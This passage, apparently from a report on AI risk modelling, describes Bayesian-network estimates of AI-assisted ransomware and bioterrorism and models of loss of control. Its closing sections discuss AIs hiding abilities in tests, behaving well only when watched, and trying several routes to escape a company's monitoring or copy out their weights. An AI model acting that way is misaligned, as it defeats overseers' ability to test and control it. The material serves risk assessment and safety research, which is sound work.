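| 7 | State-level hackers | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| 8 | State-level hackers | Electricity company serving several states | Sabotage | Higher |
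| 9 | A leading state's top unit | Large defence contractor | Theft of weapons designs | Lower |

Murray and colleagues count all harm in dollars, even when an attack on a power supply could kill people. They pair scenario 5 with 6, and 7 with 8, to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger and better-defended targets.

Each model has the same four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The models break the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or spreading to other machines. Murray and colleagues decided against mapping every route through one typical company network instead, because no single network is typical, data at that level of detail are scarce, and experts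 would have had too many probabilities to estimate.

The drawback of using tactics is that each question covers a lot. An attacker may have to move between machines many times, and an expert has to give one probability for all of those moves together, allowing for the later moves being easier once the first has worked.

### A ransomware model from start to finish

The paper sets out scenario 5 in full. In it, a gang breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public website or device. The gang copies the firm's data, locks the firm's files, and demands money to unlock the files and to keep the data private.

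To calculate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues start with their estimate of about 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who rent their malware from a larger group. They assume that 200 of these are gangs of about ten people, that 40% of the gangs target firms of this size, that 40% of those both copy and lock the data, and that 29% of those break in this way. This leaves about 9 gangs, which they round to 10, with a range from 1 to 40.

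They estimate the number of attempts per year in three ways. A gang of ten has time for about 150 attacks, records of successful attacks suggest 350, and a gang that needs a payment every month to stay together would have to make 400. They choose 200, with a range from 75 to 500, and give most weight to the first estimate. The other two estimates assume that 10% of attacks succeed, but the success rate in the finished model is 6.4%. At that rate they would be about 550 and 625, both above the top of the range.

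The 6.4% is the product of the success probabilities of nine steps. The model uses 11 of the 14 tactics, but two of them, scouting for targets and preparing tools, are set to a 100% chance of success because an attack can't begin without them. If AI makes a gang better at either, the model can reflect the improvement only in a later step or in the number of attempts.

Murray and colleagues estimate the damage per successful attack at $815,000, of which $650,000 is recovery costs. The other $165,000 is ransom, because they assume that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. They derive the $550,000 from a survey by the security company Sophos, which gives an average payment of $106,000 for firms of this size. Murray and colleagues treat that average as a median and multiply it by about five, the ratio of mean to median demands in an earlier survey. If $106,000 was already a mean, the damage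 per attack would be $682,000, which is only 16% less because recovery costs make up most of the total.

Multiplying everything gives

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

As a check, they calculate what the gangs would earn. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member before costs. If all 3,000 or so people in the business earned as much, total ransoms would be about $600 million, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. This gives some support to the combined estimate of attempts, success rate and ransom size, although errors in these could offset each other. The check doesn't test the number of gangs, which cancels out of the calculation, or the recovery costs, which are four-fifths of the damage.

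### Entering the AI's ability

To add AI to their models, Murray and colleagues looked at about two dozen cyber benchmarks. They wanted tasks that resemble real attacks, that a program can mark consistently, and that can be ranked by difficulty, including some that the best AIs could not yet solve. They chose Cybench, the set of competition exercises used in the pilot study, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

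The researchers tied each risk factor to one of two benchmarks, BountyBench or Cybench. Some of the matches are close, such as BountyBench for breaking into a public website, but others are not. For ransom negotiation they used Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography tasks indicate how well the gang can lock the files. They admit that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either benchmark.

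BountyBench doesn't order its 47 tasks by difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank them in four ways and combined the rankings. They also needed to express an AI's results as a single level, the hardest task it can solve. The best system they knew of, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and these ranks add up to 113. Starting from the easiest task, ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including rank 15 would take the total past 113, so they entered the AI as able to solve tasks 1 to 14.

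It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The experts were estimating the effect of an AI that solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, and no such AI existed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that AIs don't pass tasks in order of difficulty, and that BountyBench's published results were out of date, so newer AIs might have scored higher.

The late-2025 level is also a composite, because its Cybench level comes from a different AI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That AI had solved about 20 of the 37 tasks it was tested on.

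### Nine people and five personas

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked only on the small-firm ransomware model, which has ten factors that AI might change. Each expert had 50 estimates to make, one for each factor at each of five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave the four IDEA numbers and a written reason. They did this in two rounds, with an online workshop run by professional forecasters in between.

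Much of the discussion was about whether a lack of technical skill limits gangs. Some experts expected AI to bring in new gangs, while others said the hard part is being accepted as an affiliate, which takes money and a reputation. Some thought automation would allow many more attacks, while others thought a gang wouldn't want the police attention those attacks would bring. The experts disagreed sharply about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. One argument was that the two abilities used to improve together, but newer training methods can produce an AI that is excellent at technical work and no better at writing.

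The experts' ranges varied in quality. If all nine had similar information, anyone far from the group's average had reason to be less sure and give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if an expert's ranges always widen as their estimates get further from the group's. The correlation averaged 0.38, with a low of 0.08 and a high of 0.8. One expert apparently didn't look at the no-AI baseline and gave a figure with AI that was a third of it.

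Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues used their language-model estimator. Here it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model whose Cybench score set the late-2025 level. The estimator's five fictional specialists included a network defender, a malware analyst and an AI security researcher. One human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values.

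On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of recovery, their estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is about one-eleventh as large. This may explain why the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

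The gap is hard to interpret at the late-2025 level because the two groups assessed slightly different AIs. The human experts worked with fewer benchmark tasks, and the Cybench task that represented their late-2025 level took the fastest people 11 minutes to solve, compared with 43 minutes for the simulated experts' task. The human experts therefore predicted a larger effect from a weaker AI. For the AI that solves every benchmark task, both groups used the same tasks, and the human experts' estimates were still much higher.

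That doesn't mean the human experts were right. The mean of their estimates was above the middle half of the simulated outcomes, which happens when a few very high values pull the mean up. If eight experts say that AI doubles the risk and one says that it multiplies the risk by 100, the mean multiplier is nearly 13, which none of them estimated.

The prompts may also have made the simulated experts too cautious. For example, the network defender is instructed to give "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", and another persona is "risk-averse". The five personas agreed with each other more than the nine people did. In some cases they gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI. Every estimate assumed that the AI could also solve all the easier tasks, so greater ability should never have reduced the estimated risk.

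### What AI adds to the ransomware model

The paper lists the simulated experts' values for this model. The table below gives the peak of each distribution, which is roughly the most likely value. The three rows in bold come from multiplying the others.

| | No AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
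| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Locking the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| **Four other steps combined** | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| **Chance that an attack succeeds** | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
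| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| **Annual loss** | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

(The first total is $104 million, not $102 million, because it uses the unrounded damage of $815,000.) By this rough method, late-2025 AI multiplies the annual loss by about 2.4 and the stronger AI by about 5.3. The loss more than doubles because nearly every factor rises a little, though none rises a lot.

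The four steps in the combined row stay at 59% because Murray and colleagues, to save the experts' time, didn't ask about any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success. Each of the four had little room to improve, but if AI made all of them certain, the overall chance of success would be 1.7 times as high.

In the study's simulation, 90% of the annual losses with late-2025 AI were between $9 million and $1.7 billion, and the distribution peaked at $103 million. With the stronger AI, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion and the peak was $196 million.

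The peak of $103 million and the baseline of $102 million are calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't mean that AI makes no difference. The baseline is a product of most likely values. The simulated total has a long upper tail, so its peak is well below the product of the most likely values of its inputs, and its mean is well above it. If the simulated losses roughly follow a bell curve on a log scale, their mean is about $450 million. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing one simulated mean by another.

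Much of the 200-fold range for late-2025 AI comes from uncertainty about today's crime. Nobody knows whether there are 1 or 40 gangs of this kind today, and that uncertainty carries over into every estimate with AI. Even if all the experts agreed that AI would raise the number of gangs by exactly 20%, the range for the annual loss would be as wide as before. The study calculates its error bars by dividing the whole range with AI by a fixed baseline, so they combine uncertainty about AI with uncertainty about today's crime. The program could separate the two by drawing a baseline value for each factor and then multiplying it by an uncertain gain.

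### Results across the scenarios

Late-2025 AI increased the estimated risk most for the lone amateur who commits invoice fraud. The simulated experts cited AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients, which are abilities that neither benchmark tests. The language model must have used information from its training about AIs of that generation, so in this scenario the score only indicated how advanced the AI was.

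Beyond that, Murray and colleagues found no clear link between an attacker's skill and the benefit from AI. In the scenario with the larger electricity company, late-2025 AI couldn't yet help with the sophisticated parts of the attack, according to the simulated experts, but an AI able to solve the whole benchmark probably could.

The models gave little evidence that AI lets gangs move from small victims to bigger ones. The number of gangs attacking small firms rose, while the number attacking large companies hardly changed. For electricity companies, the number of attackers grew more for the large target, but the number of successful attacks grew more for the small one.

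### Two scenarios where the risk appeared to fall

With late-2025 AI, the estimated risk fell for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage. Murray and colleagues give two reasons.

The first is a real, if debatable, claim about AI. The simulated experts thought that the tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but that a top state unit could mostly avoid this, so they reduced its estimates only slightly. Small reductions still compound when multiplied, so if each of four factors falls by 10%, their product falls by about 34%.

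The second reason is an error in the estimates. Some baseline ranges are very lopsided, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. In the small-firm model, for example, the baseline number of gangs has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 1 to 40. Fitting the study's usual curve to these numbers gives a mean of about 18. If an estimator keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10. The model's results would then show AI cutting the number of gangs by 45%, even though the estimator meant that nothing would change.

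The same error lowered individual factors in several scenarios where the total still rose, so the seven increases may be too small. It may also partly explain why the models did not find that gangs move on to large companies. One remedy would be to ask the simulated experts to estimate the no-AI values as well, and to compare their estimates for attacks using AI with that baseline. The narrow ranges would then affect both sets of estimates.

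### Dividing the credit among the factors

Murray and colleagues also wanted to know which of the four factors accounts for most of the change. Because the factors multiply, the answer depends on the order in which we change them. Suppose the baseline loss is $100 million, and AI doubles the number of attackers and raises the success rate by half. The extra attackers account for $100 million of the increase if we add them first, but $150 million if we raise the success rate first.

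Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with this by averaging over every possible order. For a factor i,

φᵢ = average over all orders of [f(with i added) − f(before i is added)]

where f is the result to be explained. Murray and colleagues choose the logarithm of the total risk for f. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so adding factor i always changes f by the same amount, whatever came before it:

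φᵢ = ln(mean of factor i with AI / mean of factor i without AI)

The Shapley value here is the logarithm of how many times larger the factor has become, because all the orders give that same answer.

Dividing each factor's logarithm by the sum of the four absolute values gives shares that can be compared across scenarios. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, leaves the number of attempts unchanged, multiplies the success rate by 1.5 and multiplies the damage per attack by 0.75. The logarithms are 0.69, 0, 0.41 and −0.29, so the shares are 50%, 0%, 29% and −21%.

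These shares don't show how large the change was. If AI raised the risk by 1% in one scenario and a hundredfold in another, the shares could be identical. The calculation also uses the mean of each factor separately, so it leaves out any tendency for experts who expect more attackers to also expect more success.

By this measure, no factor was the largest contributor in all nine scenarios. A factor that contributed most in one could contribute nothing, or even fall, in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The reasons in the simulated experts' answers were that more attacks would raise the risk of arrest and require equipment the attackers didn't have.

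Murray and colleagues applied the same method to the steps of the attack. Five tactics stood out: getting in, running code, gaining administrator rights, spreading, and the final damage. In the small-firm model, these are the only five steps for which anyone was asked to estimate the effect of AI, because the rule about steps with an 85% chance of success had already excluded the others. A company that used this result to decide where to spend its security budget might neglect steps that were never examined.

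### What the network form adds

These networks only work forward, predicting the annual loss from fixed benchmark scores. The experts judged each step given only the previous one, so you can't use the networks to answer arbitrary questions about one step given another.

Murray and colleagues say that conditioning each step on only the previous one gives the right overall probability, because an attack fails if any step fails. That reason isn't sufficient, since every step was also necessary in the three-step example in the second section, where conditioning on only the previous step gave 0.23 instead of 0.26. The method is exact if experts take "the previous step succeeded" to mean "the attack has got this far". The written reasons for the baseline often mention what the attacker must already have achieved, which suggests that the modellers read it that way.

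With the scores fixed, the calculation is close to a spreadsheet that multiplies random draws. A network can do more when the score is uncertain, because one benchmark affects several factors at once. In the ransomware model, the number of gangs, their attempts and three of the steps all depend on BountyBench. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be at the late-2025 level or to solve the whole benchmark. Multiplying the averages of the five factors would ignore that they rise together, but with the values in the table this would lower the answer by only about 4%, so the network's advantage is small for this model.

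The stronger argument for the diagram, given in the first section, is that critics can challenge a single arrow or value. Murray and colleagues add in their methodology paper that building a risk model is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, and that a numerical prediction is easier to prove wrong than one that uses words such as "significantly".

The model could also be updated with data on real attacks. Each simulated draw contains a number of gangs, a number of attempts and a success rate, which together give an expected number of successful attacks. If investigators could count the attacks of this type in a year, a modeller could give more weight to the draws that fit the count, as in likelihood weighting. This would revise the estimates of all three factors without asking the experts more questions.

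### Defenders, safeguards and missing harm

The models assume that attackers use AI but defences stay the same. Murray and colleagues justify this by citing work suggesting that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Yet in the table above, if better defences at just one step cut the chance of getting into the network from 66% to 28%, the annual loss with late-2025 AI would fall back to the baseline.

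The models also assume that every attacker can fully use the AI, either because its safeguards are easy to get around or because anyone can download it. The paper suggests that later versions could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets access. That factor should apply only to the increase in risk, because criminals without AI carry on as before. If AI would multiply the loss by 2.4 and half the attackers could use it, the loss would be about 1.7 times the baseline. Halving the whole loss would underestimate it at 1.2 times the baseline.

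The models treat each step as either a success or a failure, so they leave out attacks that partly work. A gang might get into a network but leave traces that make the gang easier to catch later. Or it might copy the data but fail to lock the files, and the victim would still lose money. The damage estimates probably also miss the worst cases, for the reasons given in the section on sampling.

New kinds of attack are harder to model. If amateurs never attack nuclear facilities today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. The modeller would have to estimate the number of such attackers without any existing cases to work from.

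The nine results also do not add up to the total risk from AI-assisted cybercrime, because Murray and colleagues had to make each scenario narrow for the questions to be precise enough to answer. The small-firm model covers ten of an estimated 700 ransomware affiliates. In scenario 3, the criminals only steal and sell passwords, and most of the damage happens later, when the buyers use them. The model includes a rough allowance for ransomware attacks by those buyers but nothing for other uses. Murray and colleagues suggest linking such models, so that the output of one becomes an input to the next.

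### From typical attackers to a particular AI

In August 2026, SaferAI published a risk report on a single product rather than AI in general. The product was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards. The assumption of full access is therefore much more realistic for GLM-5.2 than for an AI that people can use only through a company's website.

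In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and that its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. If so, criminals could download an AI with these abilities about four months after a leading company first offered them under its own controls. A risk model that covers a single year would therefore need a lower value for access in the first few months and one close to 100% after that.

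## Does the method carry over to biological misuse and loss of control?

Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks. They believe it also suits biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which an AI acts against its operators' intentions and they can't stop it. They believe this because each of these risks has an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. They don't claim the same for bias or the effects of AI on jobs.

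The method extends more easily to biological misuse than to loss of control, because the actor is still a person who wants to do harm. A modeller can ask the same questions as before about how many people try, how often they succeed and how bad the result is. In loss of control, the AI takes the attacker's place, and there has been no catastrophe to use as a baseline.

### A small network for epidemic risk

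In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, the institute behind the AIRO dashboard, published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. The median expert gave 0.3% at first, and 1.5% on the assumption that an AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

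These answers form a Bayesian network with two nodes, the test result and the epidemic. If p is the probability that an AI passes and q is the risk if none does, then

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × q

Since q can't be negative, p can't be more than 20%. (This equation holds for one person's consistent answers, but not necessarily for the medians of a group.) A limit of 20% fits the participants' answers about timing, because most of them expected no AI to pass until after 2030.

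An AI passed much sooner, in the months after they gave their forecasts and before the institute published them. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3, which matched the top virologists in data from April 2025. Entering this result as evidence raises the network's estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. But an expert who thought an AI was years away from passing may have assumed that one able to pass would also be much better at everything else. After learning that o3 had passed, she might reasonably change the 1.5% in her table instead of accepting it as her new estimate.

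A later survey suggests that forecasters didn't move to the higher figure. After the o3 result was public, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for forecasts for 2028 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median was again 0.3%, although the question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. These were different people, and some may not have known about o3, so the comparison can't show how the first group would have updated.

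The risk estimates for the 13 assumptions also can't be combined. The institute thinks AI has probably met a second assumption, strong answers to long questions about biological threats. If two assumptions each raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, the risk when both hold could still be 1.5%, because both may be signs of the same general progress in AI. Multiplying the risk by five for each assumption would instead give 7.5%. Choosing between these figures requires an estimate of the risk when both assumptions hold, which the published medians don't include.

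The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards, assuming an AI that enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, and at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these estimates, the measures would remove about 90% of the increase over the baseline. However, the measures include keeping the most capable models closed, so we can infer little from the figure about a model that anyone can download, like GLM-5.2 in the previous section.

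### From a laboratory trial to a probability of harm

Parry and colleagues ran their survey alongside the trial in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of the beginners with AI to succeed, but only 5.2% did. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and the superforecasters were the closest, at 16%. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, but the result is a reason not to rely on biologists alone for the probabilities in a biological network.

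Once they knew the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said how they would react to a future trial:

| Beginners who succeed with AI | Median risk of a large outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Five times as many successful beginners would roughly double the risk, and ten times as many would roughly quadruple it. We would get about these figures if a third of the risk rose in proportion to the number of successful beginners and the other two-thirds, from causes such as accidents in professional laboratories, stayed the same. No forecaster gave this explanation, but we could test it with a network that has separate nodes for beginners and other causes.

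A model with more steps shows where such a relationship might come from. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 paper, recommends analysing the whole chain, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, and criticises assessments that look only at what an AI knows about biology. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. The model multiplies six factors:

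1. the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
2. the share who could succeed in a laboratory
3. the share of those who would also get past the obstacles outside it
4. the probability that such a person tries in a given year
5. the probability that an attempt becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
6. the number of deaths.

Righetti's AI scenario assumes that a randomised trial has found a rise from 1% to 11% in the share of science graduates who could succeed in the laboratory, and that AI can produce a satisfactory plan. With no new safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

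Only one of the changes in this scenario comes from the trial result. Righetti also doubles the success rate of people with doctorates in laboratory biology. For everyone else, Righetti doubles the probability of trying, because people may be more willing to attempt something they expect to work. Without this extra willingness, which no laboratory trial can measure, the model's central values would give a risk about two-fifths lower. Righetti leaves the success rate outside the laboratory unchanged even though AI now helps with planning, assuming that the people who newly reach this stage are less able on average and that this cancels the benefit.

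The same central values imply that people with doctorates account for roughly 70% of the risk without AI but only about 20% with it. The baseline estimate therefore depends mostly on a guess about how many biologists with doctorates would ever try, and the estimate with AI depends mostly on a guess about how many graduates would.

Righetti's 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. The lower end rises by a factor of about 7.5 and the upper end by a factor of about nine, so the relative increase varies much less across the range than either risk estimate does. As in the ransomware model, much of the uncertainty about today's risk carries over into the estimate with AI.

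Righetti's baseline and the institute's are within a factor of two, but they describe different events, and Righetti used the institute's survey as one of the sources for the model. Their closeness is therefore weak evidence that either is right. History can't settle whether either is right, because the lack of recent biological attacks puts only a loose upper limit on the risk, as Murray and colleagues point out. A yearly risk of 0.15% would give a 93% chance of no such epidemic in 50 years, and a yearly risk of 1% would still give a 61% chance.

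Another difficulty in biology, which cyber modellers face less often, is that publishing the reasons for an estimate could be dangerous. The surveyed forecasters split into two clusters on whether an attempt would become an epidemic. Righetti gave the survey little weight and relied heavily on private conversations. Some details of those conversations are available only to certain decision-makers on request, so outside critics can't fully check the argument for the number in the table.

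Righetti and John Halstead have applied a similar approach to self-spreading programs that destroy data. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, they assume that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to find the rare software flaws such programs need. In a small pilot survey, this assumption roughly tripled the median probability of an attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026. For these programs, they had real cases to start from, including the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017.

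### Loss of control as a tree and as a chain

Research on loss of control began by mapping how it could happen. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum's 2017 fault tree starts from a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in every respect. They focus on an AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. In outline, such an AI has to come into existence, people have to fail to contain it, and its goals have to make its actions harmful. They then break each condition down into the events that could cause it. They added influence diagrams, which also include decisions, to show where people could intervene.

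If the tree's gates are right, it shows even without numbers that preventing any one of the necessary conditions would prevent this kind of catastrophe. It can't show which condition would be easiest to prevent.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put numbers on a related argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His chain has six premises about the period up to 2070, and he estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

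| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AIs that plan and pursue goals | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to make them safe than to make unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
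| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes in the premises can produce a change that large. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, or between 6 and 12 percentage points, doubles the product.

Multiplying the probabilities is exact because each one is conditional on all the earlier premises. The chain leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways, such as one caused by unsafe AIs when safe ones would have been no harder to build. Like the cyberattack networks, it also contains too few probabilities to work backwards from damage to its causes.

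### A full network for misaligned AI

An entrant with expertise in modelling complex inference built a full Bayesian network for misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) for a contest that the philanthropic Future Fund announced in 2022. In this network, for example, the incentive to build an advanced AI also affects whether anyone uses it. A simulation program runs the network repeatedly with different sets of probabilities.

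| | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | 1.7% (± 1.3) | 6.5% (± 4.3) |
| The same, if someone has built an AI with general human-level ability | 5.3% (± 3.4) | 11.2% (± 6.9) |

Dividing the first row by the second gives an implied chance that such an AI exists of about 32% by 2070 and 58% by 2100. Much of the increase in the first row between those dates therefore comes from a forecast of when people will build it, and the rest from a view of how dangerous it would be.

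The entrant argues that leaving out causes leads to wrong answers, and illustrates this with a small example. There is a 30% chance that building the AI is feasible and an 80% chance that someone builds it if so, which gives 24%. Now we add the incentive, which is present with probability 0.6. If the AI is feasible, someone builds it with probability 0.9 when the incentive is present and 0.05 when it is absent. The result is

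0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.168

or about 17%. The entrant treats the difference as an error caused by the simpler structure. But the new numbers imply a 56% chance of building a feasible AI, which contradicts the original 80%. Someone who had already allowed for weak incentives when saying 80% would get 24% from either diagram. Adding the node is useful because it exposes the contradiction, and the expert then has to decide which number she believes.

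### Maps of the argument

Both of these models start with one person's idea of how a catastrophe would happen. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project also tried to include the disagreements between people. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) describes the plan to map the main hypotheses and the points on which people's conclusions depend, then turn the map into software. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents the result, which builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah and draws on a literature review and discussions with experts.

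The software can accept probabilities, but the project mainly produced the structure, which helps two people find where they disagree. Someone who thinks AI will improve gradually and someone who expects a sudden jump can follow the arrows from that belief to see what else it affects. They can't use the map to work out which of them is right, or how much their disagreement matters, until they supply probabilities for the rest of it.

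Drawing such a map takes a lot of work, so Valentin Meyer tried to automate part of it with language models. His master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), presents AMTAIR, a system that turns written arguments into Bayesian networks. According to the chapter *AMTAIR*, the system first extracts what influences what, then the probabilities, and a person can check the structure in between. The system also checks that the network has no loops and that the probabilities are consistent.

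Carlsmith's report is the thesis's main complex example. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* explains that it is well suited to extraction because it gives a probability and detailed reasons for each premise. Few arguments about AI are that explicit. According to the *Discussion* chapter, when the system can't determine whether one claim supports another or is merely related to it, the original text is often ambiguous too. Extraction could therefore help writers find ambiguities in a draft, but it can't make the argument more reliable, because a correctly extracted network still contains the author's own estimates. If several authors took their numbers from the same source, extracting all their arguments would produce several networks but little new evidence.

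### When the nodes are claims

Some nodes in an argument map are events and others are claims, such as "our tests would have revealed a dangerous ability". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it consists entirely of claims. The main claim is supported by several smaller ones, each of which is supported by other claims or by evidence such as test results.

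The arrows in a diagram of claims represent support rather than causation. In the example network, an arrow runs from the AI's capability to its evaluation result, because capability affects the result. In a safety case, the evaluation result supports a claim about capability, so the arrow may run the other way. A modeller still needs the causal network to predict the effect of a change a developer makes.

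*Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Steve Barrett and colleagues, examines how to put a probability on a safety case's main claim. (Barrett also worked on SaferAI's cyber models.) Its example is an argument that an AI isn't capable enough to help much with cyberattacks. The researchers found it difficult to quantify their confidence, but trying to do so helped them improve the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models carry out a Delphi study on the claims at the bottom of the argument's diagram.

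Long arguments make high confidence hard to reach. If a safety case needs ten independent claims and we are 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only 60%. To be 95% sure of all ten, we would have to be 99.5% sure of each. To be 99.9% sure of all ten, we would have to be 99.99% sure of each, which is more certainty than most evidence about an AI can provide.

Each step added to a model of an attack is another point where the attacker could fail, so multiplying the probabilities makes harm look less likely. The same multiplication makes a safety case look weaker as claims are added, because any of them could be false. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result from a long attack chain and a worrying one from a long safety case about the same AI.

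The product also assumes that the claims are independent. Without that assumption, the probability that ten claims at 95% are all true could be anywhere from 50%, if no two are ever false together, to 95%, if they are always false together. Murray and colleagues list this as a weakness of simple ways to combine confidence, and accept that the difficulty of reaching high confidence partly applies to their own method. They think that ranges and Monte Carlo simulation can still support confident conclusions. Simulation can show how doubts about the individual claims affect the main claim, but it can't remove those doubts.

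An AI may be safe even if the argument for its safety fails. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the argument holds, meaning that all ten claims are true and the AI is safe, and a 90% chance that the AI is still safe if any claim is false. The probability that it is safe is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. Calculating this requires an estimate of how likely the AI is to be safe when the argument fails, which a safety case usually doesn't contain.

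Tests may underestimate an AI, either because they are done poorly or because the AI hides its abilities, and this could affect nearly every claim. Murray and colleagues expect that if modellers included this possibility, it would have more influence than any other quantity. If there is a 10% chance that an AI hid its abilities and all ten claims rely on its test results, the developer can't be more than 90% confident in the argument, however well each test went. To be more confident, she would need evidence from a source the AI couldn't have influenced.

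### What changes between the domains

| | Cyberattack | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Many, but incompletely reported | Very few, and no deliberate epidemic | No catastrophe |
| Steps | Public catalogues of attackers' actions | Known in outline, with some details secret | Modellers disagree about what the steps are |
| Adversary | Wants money or strategic advantage, and changes methods | Rarely tries, for reasons that are hard to predict | May not exist, depending on the AI's goals |
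| Who chooses the actions | Mostly a person | A person | The AI |

The last row makes the biggest difference to the network. When a person chooses the route, a modeller can fix that route in the scenario and estimate each step. An AI that acts for itself may try many routes, including some that nobody listed. Suppose there are five routes out of a company's control, each with an independent safeguard that stops 90% of attempts. An AI that picks one route at random succeeds 10% of the time. An AI that can try all five without anyone noticing, or can tell in advance which safeguards will fail, succeeds 41% of the time. The safeguards are equally reliable in both cases, so testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

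The AI's goals would also be a common cause of several nodes, since they could affect how it behaves in tests, when people are watching and when they aren't. In a chain that estimates each of these from the one before, good behaviour in a test would lower the estimated risk, even though an AI planning to misbehave later would have a reason to behave well in the test.

A causal chain can still work for a narrow question, such as whether an AI will copy itself out of a particular company's computers within the next few months. The AI would have to gain access to its own files, get them past monitoring and find somewhere to run. Engineers can stage such attempts and count how many the monitoring catches. This is closer to testing a pump than to estimating an amateur's chance of starting an epidemic. The counts would apply only to the methods the engineers tried.

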